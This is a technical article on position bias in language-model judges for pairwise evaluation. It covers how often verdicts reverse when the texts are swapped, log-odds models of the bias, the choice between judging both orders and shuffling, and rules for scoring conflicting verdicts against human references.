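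The better layout depended on the judge. Putting the article above the summaries nearly halved reversals for GPT-5-mini but raised them from 33% to 53% for DeepSeek.

To check how much of this was chance, the researchers also ran identical prompts three times on 50 of the articles, with the article below. The next table compares how often verdicts changed between identical calls with how often they reversed after a swap, across the three runs.

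| Judge | Identical calls that disagreed | Reversals after a swap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.6% | 45–47% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4.1% | 31–33% |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.8% | 42–46% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 14.9% | 21–26% |

For GPT-4o-mini, chance explains almost none of the reversals. A judge as changeable as GPT-OSS-120b would reverse its verdict on about 15% of pairs even without position bias, which is more than half of GPT-OSS-120b's actual rate. The two more changeable judges both reason before they answer, and their reasoning varies from call to call even when the evaluator asks for temperature zero or can't set a temperature.

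The verdicts that survived the swap rarely contradicted one another. Zarei and colleagues looked at groups of three summaries of the same article and kept those in which the judge picked the same winner in both orders for every pair. At most 1.7% of these groups contained a circle, in which the first summary beat the second, the second beat the third and the third beat the first. Random choices would produce circles in a quarter of them. But in the worst case, DeepSeek with the article above, only 117 of 800 groups had consistent winners for all three pairs.

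The summaries were only slightly more similar in pairs where the verdict reversed than in pairs where it stayed the same. On a standard measure of similarity in meaning, which gives 1 to identical texts, the reversed pairs averaged 0.876 and the consistent ones 0.868. Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges fall back on position whenever they must choose without a clear difference in quality.

This is plausible, but the similarity test provides little evidence either way. Almost all the pairs were close paraphrases, so similarity varied little. The measure also captures shared content, not quality. Two summaries can be nearly identical except for a wrong date in one, and a judge that detects the error should easily choose the other. No people compared the summaries, so it is unknown how many of the reversed pairs were equal in quality.

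### Why identical texts seem to show almost no bias

Soumik's *Judging the Judges* (2026), which shares its main title with the paper by Shi, Ma and colleagues, reports position bias of 0.04 or less for five judges. This appears to contradict these figures, but those judges compared identical texts and could answer "equal". Similarly, Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that their judges always called two identical answers a tie.

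The bias is so low there because the answer format allows "equal". When the two texts are identical, swapping them doesn't change the prompt. A deterministic judge that must choose a winner will therefore pick the same slot both times, so its reversal rate will be 100%, however good it is. A judge that chose at random would reverse half of the pairs. When "equal" is allowed, the right answer is obvious and doesn't depend on the slot.

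Allowing ties helps much less when the texts are similar but not identical. The prompt that Zheng and colleagues used for their pairs of GPT-3.5 answers also allowed ties, yet GPT-4 gave conflicting verdicts on about a third of those pairs and Claude-v1 on about three quarters. A judge can tell that two texts are identical just by matching the words, but it has to weigh their strengths and weaknesses to call two different texts equally good. Offering "equal" as an option can even make things worse, as it did for DeepSeek in the test by Zarei and colleagues.

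A model will practically never write the same summary as a person, so the test on identical texts is of very little use for interpreting win rates against human references.

The figures may also measure different things. GPT-OSS-120b reversed its verdict on 24% of the summary pairs with the article below, but the reversals went almost equally in both directions, so the first slot's share of all verdicts was only about half a percentage point below 50%. An evaluator could correctly report that this judge was nearly unbiased toward either slot, or that it reversed its verdict on about a quarter of the pairs.

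The choice of judge can't explain the whole difference between studies, because the same judges are more consistent in some than in others. When Norman and colleagues swapped the order of the texts, GPT-OSS-120b changed its verdict on 5.2% of pairs from MT-Bench and 11.5% from JudgeBench, a harder set on which one answer is objectively correct. On the summaries by Zarei and colleagues, it changed its verdict on 24 to 25% of pairs. Those summaries were unusually close in quality, and the judge was not allowed to call a tie.

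Shi, Ma and colleagues likewise report that judges become more consistent as the gap in quality between two systems grows. Part of this relationship comes from their method, which measures the gap by how far a system's win rate is from 50% and counts each conflict as half a win. Conflicts therefore pull the win rate toward 50%, so a large measured gap can appear only where the judge is consistent. If a judge is consistent on 60% of the pairs, the win rate must lie between 20% and 80%, even if one system is far better than the other. The comparison of GPT-3.5 with LLaMA-13B is better evidence, because there were good reasons to expect LLaMA-13B to do badly before any judge saw its answers.

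### How the newest judges do

Norman and colleagues report the broadest figures on recent models, from tests they ran in March and April 2026. For eight of their 17 judges, the table shows the share of verdicts that changed after a swap and how often the judge picked the correct answer on JudgeBench.

| Judge | Changed on MT-Bench | Changed on JudgeBench | Correct on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
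| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5% | 2.0% | 96.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 95.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 8.5% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 10.5% | 81.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8.8% | 18.8% | 79.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.7% | 25.3% | 66.4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 18.9% | 36.7% | 64.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.7% | 38.0% | 67.6% |

Averaged over all 17 judges, the rate at which verdicts changed with the order rose from 9.9% on MT-Bench to 17.3% on the harder JudgeBench. But Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 changed their verdicts less often on the harder set. They could nearly always tell which answer was correct, so the order hardly mattered. Llama 3.3 70B changed its verdict three times as often on JudgeBench as on MT-Bench, and was right on only two thirds of the pairs. Whether two texts are close therefore depends on the judge. Two solutions to a math problem may look equally convincing to a judge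 that can't solve it, while a better judge will see that one is wrong.

The drop in conflicting verdicts from 35% of pairs for GPT-4 in 2023 to 3.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 cannot be attributed entirely to better judges, because the tests used different kinds of pairs. Each 2023 pair contained two answers from the same model. The later test used the regular MT-Bench pairs, which contain answers from different models that are often easier to tell apart. No study here tests the newest judges on the 2023 pairs.

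Norman and colleagues also switched off or limited the reasoning that many of these models can do before they answer. It is uncertain whether more reasoning would make the judges more consistent. In the study by Shi, Ma and colleagues, the early reasoning model o1-mini was consistent on 76% of MT-Bench pairs and 84% of DevBench pairs, compared with 82% and 83% for GPT-4.

The image-editing study has figures for slightly newer models. Swapping the images changed about 10% of verdicts for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 15% for GPT-5.5 and 20% for Kimi K2.5. These rates include cases where only one of the two verdicts was a tie. Norman and colleagues found lower rates for Kimi K2.5 on text, 9.5% and 12.1%, so a judge that is consistent on one kind of work may be less consistent on another. Neither study covers the strongest models available in December 2026.

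Presentation order remains a problem for small, cheap judges, which evaluators often choose because judging every pair twice is expensive. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) swapped the answers in 1,120 pairs and found inconsistent verdicts on 25.3% of them for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 76.2% for Llama3-8B. Random verdicts would be inconsistent on half of the pairs with two options, and on two thirds with three. Llama3-8B did worse than either, which is possible only if it strongly favors certain verdicts regardless of the texts.

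Even similar small models can differ in how often they favor the answer shown first. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), that answer won most of the judgments on 21 of 29 questions when GPT-4o-mini was the judge, and on 17 of 29 when GPT-4.1-mini was. Chance alone could easily produce the second result, but 29 questions are too few to show that GPT-4.1-mini has no bias.

None of these tests of newer judges compares a model's writing with a person's. The closest figures are still the DevBench results, which come from older judges and from software work. An evaluator who wants to know the rate for a new set of human references has to measure it. If the judge already sees every pair in both orders, repeating one of the two calls on 200 pairs adds only 200 calls. If about 10% of the repeated verdicts differ, the estimate's standard error will be about two percentage points, which is precise enough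 to tell a judge like GPT-4o-mini from one like GPT-OSS-120b.

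## Why judge both orders instead of shuffling them?

Shuffling keeps position bias from systematically favoring the candidate or the reference. Judging both orders does the same and also shows which verdicts change when the order is swapped. But it takes two calls per pair instead of one, and an evaluator can sometimes gain more precision by using the second call on another task.

The worst design puts the reference in the same slot every time. Suppose the system's output always comes first and wins 70% of its comparisons. The system may write better than people, or the judge may favor whichever text comes first. Adding more tasks won't distinguish between these explanations, because any position bias would affect the new verdicts in the same way.

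In the second design, the evaluator picks the order at random for each pair, as Banerjee and colleagues did. The candidate then gets the favored slot about half the time. By chance, it may still come first in, say, 58 of 100 pairs, but the evaluator can prevent this by randomly choosing exactly half of the pairs to show the candidate first. The evaluator can also measure the judge's average lean toward one slot by comparing the candidate's win rates when it comes first and when it comes second. But each pair has only one verdict, so nobody can tell which verdicts a swap would have changed.

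Judging every pair in both orders shows whether a win rate near 50% comes from a judge that finds the texts about equal or from one that favors a position. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) asked small models to choose between a short story and the same story with its words scrambled. One trained version of the open model OLMo-2 picked the real story as "more creative" in only 47% of 60 pairs. It mostly answered "A" in both orders, so the 47% did not mean it found the two texts about equal. When asked for the "better" story instead, the same judge picked the real one 97% of the time.

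### A simple model of position bias

Log-odds make the effect of the slot easier to calculate. They are the natural logarithm of the odds, so log-odds of 0 correspond to a 50% chance, 1 to about 73% and 3 to about 95%. Negative values correspond to chances below 50%. Let *t* be how strongly the judge prefers the candidate to the reference, and *b* the advantage it gives to the first slot. If the judge favors the second slot, *b* is negative. The candidate's log-odds of winning are then:

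```
candidate first:   t + b
candidate second:  t − b
```

Adding the two lines cancels *b*, and subtracting them cancels *t*:

```
t = (log-odds when first + log-odds when second) / 2
b = (log-odds when first − log-odds when second) / 2
```

A judge with *t* = 1 and *b* = 2 gives the candidate log-odds of 3 when it comes first and −1 when it comes second, so the candidate wins with probability 0.953 in the first order and 0.269 in the second. Half the sum of the two log-odds is 1, the judge's preference *t*, and half their difference is 2, its bias *b*.

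An evaluator who used only the first order would know that the preference *t* and the bias *b* add up to 3, but not how much each contributes. The judge might have a strong preference and no bias (*t* = 3, *b* = 0), or it might prefer the reference and strongly favor the first slot (*t* = −1, *b* = 4). *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in general, adding any amount to the preference and subtracting it from the bias does not change how likely each verdict is in that order. Judging the same pair in both orders separates the preference from the bias.

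Extra calls in the same order don't help. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) predicted how often a judge's combined vote over both orders would end in a tie. Predictions from calls in one order were off by an average of 10.3 percentage points, whether they used 8, 16 or 32 calls. When the same number of calls was split between the two orders, the average error was 2.8 points at 8 calls and 1.4 at 32.

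If a judge returns only letters, the evaluator can't see its log-odds for a pair and has to estimate the bias from many swapped pairs. *BayesJudge* does this for three judges that compared news summaries and could also declare a tie. In the notation used here, *b* was about −0.2 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −1.1 for GPT-4o-mini and −4.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5. If two summaries were equally good and the judge named a winner, GPT-4o-mini would choose the second about 75% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 about 99% of the time. Consistent with this estimate, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the second summary in both orders on 794 pairs and the first in both orders on only one.

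The exact values may not be accurate. When the researchers tested their method on a simulated judge with a true *b* of 4, it estimated 2.8. The method starts by assuming that large biases are rare, which may be why it underestimated this one.

The model extends the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, in which each competitor has a strength and the odds that one beats another are the ratio of their strengths. In 1977, Davidson and Beaver accounted for order by multiplying the strength of whichever competitor comes first by a constant, like a home advantage in sport. In the example, the candidate is 2.7 times as strong as the reference and the constant is 7.4, so the candidate's odds of winning are about 20 to 1 when it comes first and 1 to 2.7 when it comes second.

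*DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses this extension for language-model judges and shows that the bias can sometimes be estimated even if no pair appears in both orders. Suppose system A comes first against B, B comes first against C, and C comes first against A. The differences in strength cancel around the circle, so the three log-odds add up to 3*b*. When systems face only human references, the comparisons form no circles. If the references also always occupy the same slot, the bias can't be estimated, no matter how many systems are tested.

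### Why the averaged win rate is too close to 50%

The two probabilities in the example, 0.953 and 0.269, average 0.611. A judge with the same preference but no position bias would choose the candidate with probability 0.731. Balancing the slots therefore keeps position bias from favoring either text, but the bias still pulls the result toward 50%.

This happens because a probability cannot exceed 1. The good slot raises the candidate's chance from 73% to 95%, a gain of 22 points, but the bad slot lowers it to 27%, a loss of 46. The table shows the effect for the same bias, *b* = 2, and preferences of different strengths.

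| Preference *t* | Candidate first | Candidate second | Average | Judge without bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 12% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 95% | 27% | 61% | 73% |
| 2 | 98% | 50% | 74% | 88% |
| 3 | 99% | 73% | 86% | 95% |

Shuffling has the same problem, since it produces the same average over many pairs. The 12 points lost at *t* = 1 are a lot for this field. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) collected 53 published comparisons of win rates, and the median claimed improvement was 7 points.

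*OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives a rule for how much averaging the two orders weakens a judge's preference between two nearly equal texts. Let *D* be the share of equally good pairs on which the judge picks the first text, minus the share on which it picks the second. Averaging multiplies the log-odds of the preference by about 1 − *D*². If a judge picks the first of two equal texts 90% of the time, *D* is 0.8, and averaging leaves about 36% of the log-odds.

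Most real judges lose much less sensitivity to quality when the two orders are averaged. The researchers reanalyzed published judgments from 18 judges and divided each judge's sensitivity after averaging by its sensitivity in a model that included position. For the 15 judges with usable estimates, the median ratio was 0.93. For Llama-4-Scout it was 0.54. If every pair were equally hard, a true win rate of 70% would be measured as about 69% with the median judge and 61% with Llama-4-Scout. The median ratio is probably slightly too high, because one of the three excluded judges picked the first answer in more than 99% of its swapped judgments.

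A balanced win rate of 61% may come from a judge with a mild preference and no position bias, or from one with a clear preference and a strong position bias. The reversals help distinguish the two cases.

### Averaging probabilities or log-odds

In the example, the judge favored the candidate by 3 in one order and the reference by only 1 in the other, yet its two letters would normally conflict.

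If the judge's probabilities are available, the evaluator can combine them across the two orders before picking a winner. Averaging the log-odds gives 1, which converts back to the unbiased probability of 0.731, while averaging the probabilities gives 0.611. Both favor the candidate, and with two options the two averages can never favor different texts, so either works for counting winners. Log-odds are better for measuring how much the judge prefers one text, provided the simple model holds.

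Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested this on pairs with a known better answer. Their judge, Llama-3.1-8B, could pick either answer or call a tie. When they took its most likely verdict in each order and then combined the two, it scored 56.7% on RewardBench, with half credit for ties. When they first averaged the probabilities across the two orders and then took the most likely verdict, it scored 73.1%. Both methods give the same result when the verdicts agree, so the whole gain came from pairs on which the verdicts conflicted. Many of these apparent ties therefore contained a usable preference.

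The gain depends on the judge. In a forced choice on the same collection, averaging the probabilities first raised Llama-3.1-8B from 68.9% to 74.2% and Mistral-7B from 56.3% to 63.9%, but GPT-4o only from 88.4% to 88.6%. GPT-4o had less to gain because it was already more accurate and its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1 after it explained its reasoning. When Wang and colleagues asked for the verdict without an explanation, the average spread of GPT-4o's probabilities rose from 0.002 to 0.065, on a scale from 0 to 1. An evaluator who wants to average probabilities could therefore try asking for the letter alone, though the smaller judges became less accurate when they compared two answers without explaining.

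Picking a winner from the average also turns a doubtful 0.52 into a full win. In the three-option test, this raised accuracy but increased the mean squared error, which penalizes confident mistakes, from 0.240 to 0.265. Using the average itself as a fractional score gave the same accuracy with an error of 0.222.

### When the bias depends on the text

The simple model assumes both texts gain equally from coming first. Suppose instead that the candidate has a striking opening and gains 3 from the first slot, while the reference gains 1. If the judge's true preference is still *t* = 1, the candidate's log-odds are 1 + 3 = 4 when it comes first and 1 − 1 = 0 when it comes second. Their average is 2, twice the true preference. Repeating the calls can't reveal the mistake, because the two orders give only two measurements, which can't determine three unknowns (the true preference and each text's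 gain).

It matters less if *b* differs from pair to pair but is the same for both texts within each pair, because half the sum of the log-odds still gives the right *t* for every pair. The variation is a problem when the evaluator has only letters and estimates a single *b* for the judge, as *BayesJudge* does. A single value can't be right for a judge like Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose lean changed with the task.

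Some direct evidence suggests that slot effects don't simply add up. In *AnyJev Technical Report*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had eleven models sort texts into 20 categories. Reversing the list of categories changed about 33% of the answers. They then rotated the list so that every category appeared once in each position, and averaged the logarithms of the probabilities. Under the simple model, this should have made the answers independent of the order, but reversing the list still changed 14% of answers on one task and 18% on the other. On a task with two options, the figure fell from 18% to zero, but that would happen whether or not slot effects add up, because the average always includes the same two orders.

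Swapping also doesn't remove biases about the text itself. A judge that favors long answers favors them in both positions, so this preference becomes part of *t*. The longer text stays longer after the swap, so *BayesJudge* seems wrong to suggest that the method could separate a length preference in the same way as a position bias.

### Both orders, or twice as many tasks?

An evaluator with a fixed number of judge calls can judge each pair once in a random order, or judge half as many pairs in both orders. Both methods give the same win rate on average if a pair whose winner changes with the order counts as half a win, so the choice depends on which estimate varies less by chance.

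Let *w* be that win rate and *r* the share of pairs on which the verdicts conflict, in a forced choice. A single call scores 1 or 0, which has a variance of *w*(1 − *w*). With two calls, each conflict replaces a 1 or a 0 with a half, and this lowers the variance per pair by *r*/4. But the same budget covers only half as many pairs, which doubles the variance of the average. For *C* calls in total:

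```
random order, C tasks:    w(1 − w) / C
both orders, C/2 tasks:   2 × [w(1 − w) − r/4] / C
```

Shuffling is more precise whenever *r*, the share of pairs whose verdict reverses when the order is swapped, is below 2*w*(1 − *w*), where *w* is the win rate. That threshold is 50% of pairs at a win rate of 50%, and 32% at a win rate of 80%.

The threshold is the rate at which verdicts on two unrelated tasks would differ. If the two verdicts on the same pair differ less often than that, the second partly repeats the first, and a new task would add more information. With 1,000 calls and a win rate of 50%, shuffling gives a standard error of 1.6 points. Judging 500 pairs in both orders gives 2.0 points if the verdict reverses on 20% of them, but 1.1 points if it reverses on 75%. Zarei and colleagues found reversal rates of 24 to 53% on unusually similar summaries, so even for those, shuffling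 would nearly always have been at least as precise for the same number of calls.

*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) provides some experimental support from a related problem, the order in which a prompt lists the possible scores for a single text. With ten calls per text, random orders matched human ratings almost exactly as well as perfectly balanced ones. A fixed order did clearly worse, but only for strongly biased judges. However, ten random orders mostly balance out within each text, which a single random order cannot do.

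The calculation so far treats new tasks as free. Each one needs a human-written reference and an output from the system, and together these may cost as much as *g* judge calls. Judging both orders is then more precise for the same money when:

```
r > 4w(1 − w) / (g + 2)
```

At a win rate of 50%, this simplifies to *r* > 1/(*g* + 2). If a new task costs as much as eight calls, judging both orders is better when more than 10% of pairs reverse. Hundreds of thousands of the Reddit summaries already exist, so *g* is small and shuffling makes sense. For a report that takes a professional several hours to write, *g* may be in the thousands, and a second call is almost always worth it. The same is true when the reference set is fixed and the evaluator has already used every task, since a second order can only make the average more precise.

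Besides improving precision, judging both orders shows which pairs' verdicts reverse when the order changes, which shuffling can't do. A compromise is to shuffle the order within every pair and also judge a random 200 pairs in the other order. If about 20% of those verdicts reverse, the estimated reversal rate will have a standard error of about three percentage points, which is precise enough to decide whether the remaining pairs need a second call.

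## Should conflicting verdicts count as a tie?

If the judge must pick a winner, counting conflicting verdicts as a tie doesn't distort a win rate that gives ties half credit, because half a win is the average of the two verdicts. If the judge may also answer "equal", the rule for conflicts can change the win rate by several points. In both cases, a tie that comes from conflicting verdicts is weak evidence that the two texts are equally good.

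The judge can give three answers in each order, so a pair has nine possible outcomes. The table lists them with invented counts for 100 pairs. The last three columns give the candidate's score under three rules.

| Verdict, candidate first | Verdict, candidate second | Pairs | Average | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| candidate | candidate | 40 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| candidate | equal | 14 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 |
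| equal | candidate | 6 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 |
| candidate | reference | 7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| reference | candidate | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| equal | equal | 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| equal | reference | 4 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| reference | equal | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| reference | reference | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the *strict rule*, which Zheng and colleagues used for MT-Bench, a text wins only if the judge prefers it in both orders, and any inconsistency makes the pair a tie. Under the *lenient rule*, one preference and one "equal" make a win, so conflicting verdicts count as a tie only when the judge reverses its preference. Averaging scores each verdict as 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie or 0 for a loss, then takes the mean of the two. An evaluator can also discard conflicting pairs or send them to another judge.

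### When the tie label makes no difference

Suppose the judge must pick a winner, and out of *N* pairs the candidate has *W* wins and *R* reversals. Each win puts one verdict for the candidate in both orders. Each reversal puts one in a single order. The 2*N* verdicts therefore include 2*W* + *R* for the candidate, and their average is:

```
(2W + R) / 2N = (W + R/2) / N
```

The right-hand side is the half-credit win rate with every reversal scored as a tie. With 50 wins, 20 reversals and 30 losses, this rate is 60%. If the candidate won all 20 reversals when it came first, its win rate was 70% in that order and 50% in the other, and the average of the two is also 60%.

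So reporting "50 wins, 20 ties, 30 losses" gives the same result as averaging all 200 verdicts. Calling conflicting verdicts ties matters only if someone then counts outright wins alone or leaves the ties out.

Giving ties half credit is still common. For example, *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) scores a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0.

Once "equal" is allowed, the strict rule no longer gives the average. Let *u* be the number of pairs with a win in one order and an "equal" in the other, and *v* the number with a loss and an "equal". Then:

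```
average − strict  = (u − v) / 4N
lenient − average = (u − v) / 4N
```

Averaging always gives a result halfway between those of the strict and lenient rules. In the table, *u* is 20 and *v* is 5, so the strict rule gives 60%, averaging gives 63.75% and the lenient rule gives 67.5%. If the mixed pairs lean equally both ways, all three rules agree. When one text is clearly ahead, the strict rule gives a result closer to 50% than averaging does, and the lenient rule gives one further from 50%.

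When Zarei and colleagues offered GPT-5-mini an "equal" option and placed the article above the summaries, the model answered "equal" in only one of the two orders on 26.4% of pairs. If its other verdict had favored the same system in all those pairs, the strict and lenient win rates would have differed by 13 percentage points.

Averaging is the best default, since it uses both verdicts as the judge gave them. When the judge prefers one text in one order and calls the two equal in the other, the strict rule discards the preference and the lenient rule discards the "equal". Zheng and colleagues call the strict rule conservative, which is true when the claim is that a system beats people, but the rule also makes a losing system look closer to human level.

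If the judge rates how strongly it prefers a text, the evaluator can use those ratings too. To compare their judges, Zarei and colleagues scored each preference from 1 to 3, positive for one text and negative for the other, with "equal" as 0, and added the scores from both orders. A slight preference in one order and an "equal" in the other therefore counted as a win, as under the lenient rule. A reversal could also produce a winner if the judge strongly preferred one text in one order and only slightly preferred the other after the swap.

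### Discarding the pair or asking another judge

Discarding conflicts gives the decisive win rate, which overstates the judge's preference. The judge in the earlier example has a preference of 1 for the candidate and a bias of 2 toward the first slot, both in log-odds. If its two calls vary independently, it picks the candidate in both orders with probability 0.256 and the reference in both with probability 0.035, so the candidate wins 88% of the remaining pairs. An unbiased judge with the same preference would pick the candidate 73% of the time, and averaging the biased judge's verdicts over both orders gives 61%.

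The position bias *b* cancels, because the odds of two wins against two losses are *e*^(*t*+*b*) × *e*^(*t*−*b*) = *e*^(2*t*). But the preference *t* counts twice, because the candidate has to win in both orders to stay in the sample as a winner.

Discarding conflicting verdicts also makes unreliable judges look better. On votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with users 64% of the time and Claude 53%, counting conflicts as ties. When they removed all ties, the figures rose to 87% and 84%, so Claude looked nearly as good as GPT-4, but only 1,475 of Claude's 3,062 comparisons remained, compared with 1,944 of GPT-4's 3,066. The widely quoted figure of over 80% agreement between GPT-4 and people also excludes ties. On the first round of MT-Bench questions, GPT-4 and people agreed 85% of the time without ties and 66% with them.

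Asking the same judge a third time, in a random order, doesn't help with pairs where its choice depends only on the order of the responses. The winner would then be random, as with a coin flip. Compared with counting these pairs as ties, this leaves the expected win rate unchanged but increases the random error.

A second judge can help settle conflicting verdicts if it is more consistent on those pairs, which it should also see in both orders. People can settle them when there are few. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026), two people compared 50 pairs of answers to financial questions, and a third person settled their only disagreement. If a fifth of the pairs need a second judge, the win rate partly reflects that judge's preferences, and readers need to know how many verdicts came from each judge.

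### What the strict rule did to five judges

Soumik tested the strict rule as one of nine strategies. The others were a plain prompt, a majority vote over three calls to one model, a panel of different models, a five-part scoring guide, step-by-step reasoning, a reference answer, and two combinations. The cheaper combination put the scoring guide and step-by-step reasoning in one prompt, ran it in both orders, and counted conflicting verdicts as ties. All prompts allowed "tie" as an answer.

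The main results cover two sets of labeled pairs. For the 400 pairs from MT-Bench, people had chosen a winner or declared a tie. Each of the 200 pairs from LLMBar has one clearly better answer and one that is superficially appealing. The table shows how often each judge's final verdict matched the label.

| Judge | MT-Bench: plain | MT-Bench: swap | MT-Bench: combined | LLMBar: plain | LLMBar: swap | LLMBar: combined |
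|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 65.5% | 83.5% | 76.0% | 76.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 70.0% | 78.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 62.3% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 60.0% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 78.5% | 81.0% |

On MT-Bench, the swap seemed to help every judge a little, but only Gemini 2.5 Flash's gain of 4.7 points was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests. On LLMBar, every judge did worse with the swap. Soumik reports a loss of 3 to 13 points in the text, but the results show a loss of 1.5 to 11.1 points for the swap alone. The 13-point loss was for Llama with the combined prompt.

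The opposite effects come largely from how Soumik scored ties. People had called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs ties, but with the plain prompt, four of the five judges called only 3 to 4% ties. Judging in both orders raised that to between 13 and 21%, and some of the new ties matched the human ones. On LLMBar, a tie is never the right answer. If a judge is right in one order and wrong in the other, a single call is right half the time, but the strict rule makes the pair a tie, which Soumik marks wrong.

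On LLMBar, the expected loss is half the share of pairs on which the judge is right in exactly one order. GPT-4o's loss of 11.1 points would mean that it was right in exactly one order on about 22% of pairs. If ties earned half credit, the expected loss in a forced choice would be zero.

Soumik rejected half credit because many users of a judge need a definite verdict on each pair. That is a good reason when the judge has to choose which of two answers to show someone. A win rate only needs the average to be right, so Soumik's advice to avoid swapping on clear-cut pairs does not apply here.

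The combined prompt cut Claude's ties on MT-Bench from 32.8% to 12.5%. Soumik attributes this to greater consistency between the two orders and reports smaller drops in ties for both Gemini models. But the published verdict counts show that ties rose slightly for both, from 14% to 16% and from 13% to 16%. Ties also rose for Llama and stayed level for GPT-4o.

Claude was the exception because it answered "tie" on 24% of pairs even in a single order. Asking it to reason step by step, without any swap, cut that to 4%. Most of the drop probably came from Claude no longer answering "tie", rather than from the better prompt resolving reversals. Its agreement with people was 11.5 points higher than with the plain prompt, so the ties that disappeared had often been wrong.

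### Equal texts, close calls and hidden differences

Zhao, Wang and Chen sort ties by how people judge the same pairs. In each pair, one answer has source labels, quoted evidence or other signs of citation, and the other is plain. Three judges compared the answers under prompts ranging from "choose the better answer" to increasingly strict instructions to ignore these signs.

Some pairs had the same content except for citations added to one answer, so a tie was correct. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-5.5 preferred the answer with the added citations in 85.8% of comparisons from one question set. With the strictest prompt, it always called a tie.

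In a second group of 100 pairs, people could barely tell the answers apart. The two answers in each pair reached the same conclusion from the same main evidence, but the plain one was slightly more specific. At least one of two human annotators called a tie on 96 pairs, and both preferred the plain answer on only one pair. A judge that calls these pairs ties is therefore judging them much as a careful person would.

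In the last 100 pairs, both answers were correct, but the decorated one left out a necessary reasoning step. Both annotators preferred the plain answer on 91 of these pairs, so a tie would miss a real difference. With the ordinary prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never called a tie on these pairs. With a prompt that put correctness first and completeness of support second, 28.5% of its verdicts were ties, compared with 21% for DeepSeek V4-Flash and 1% for GPT-5.5.

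The strictest prompt raised ties to between 85 and 98%, but this follows almost directly from its instruction to call a tie whenever the final answers were equally correct. The results with the milder prompt are more worrying, because an evaluator might reasonably use that prompt.

Claude's results also show how much the tie rule matters. Claude answered "equal" at least once on 42 of the 100 pairs. Since 57 of its 200 verdicts (28.5%) were ties, it must have answered "equal" in both orders on 15 pairs and in one order on 27. It chose the better answer in both orders on the other 58. The better answers' win rate is therefore 79% under the strict rule, 85.75% with averaging and 92.5% under the lenient rule. Going by the human verdicts, the win rate should be about 95%.

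The lenient rule does best here because nearly all the pairs with conflicting verdicts had an underlying difference that favored the same side. It would do worst on pairs that people can barely tell apart, where it would count a passing preference as a full win.

The judges could have detected the missing steps. In a two-stage version, they first turned each answer into a fixed record of its conclusions, supporting facts and missing links, leaving out the citations, and then compared the records. They chose the better answer 97 to 100% of the time. This method costs more than five times as much as a single call. Its first stage also notes what is missing, so part of the judging happens before the comparison.

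### Does a reversal mean the texts are close?

The judge in that study declared all the ties. A tie assigned to conflicting verdicts is harder to interpret, since the judge never rated the texts as equal.

*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) found that reversals are most common on close pairs. Six small judges compared pairs of school texts that teachers had ranked by ease of understanding, and pairs of student essays with human marks. On the school texts, GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict in both orders on 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and on 96% of the quarter that people had placed furthest apart. For the essays, the figures were 62% and 84%.

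Conflicting verdicts on close pairs can reasonably be read as "too close to call", but the judge is still not choosing at random. When GPT-5.4-mini contradicted itself, it favored the first text in 97% of cases on the school texts and 3% on the essays. It seems to default to one position, and averaging the two orders cancels that bias.

Reversals are a worse sign on distant pairs than on close ones. Across the twelve combinations of judge and collection, a judge's consistency on distant pairs correlated at 0.90 with how well its final ranking matched the human one. For close pairs the correlation was 0.25, which could easily be chance. Gemma-3-4B, the least consistent judge, gave the same verdict in both orders on only 46% of the distant pairs of school texts, so most of its assigned ties there were for pairs in which teachers had seen a difference.

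*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* tests this more directly, because people had graded one search result in every pair above the other. Four small open models gave conflicting verdicts on 24 to 45% of the pairs, and on nearly a third of the pairs that matched a best result with an unacceptable one. When a model's two verdicts agreed, they were right 85 to 93% of the time. The conflicts were therefore mostly failures to tell the results apart.

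On one set of queries, Gemma-3-4B chose the better result in both orders on 50% of the pairs, chose the worse one in both orders on 6%, and gave conflicting verdicts on 44%. The better results should have a win rate of 100%. Their half-credit win rate is 72%, and their decisive win rate is 89%. Leaving out the ties gives a more accurate figure here, but only because one result was better in every tied pair and nearly all the consistent verdicts are right. If the conflicts had fallen on pairs of equal quality, 72% would have been the better figure.

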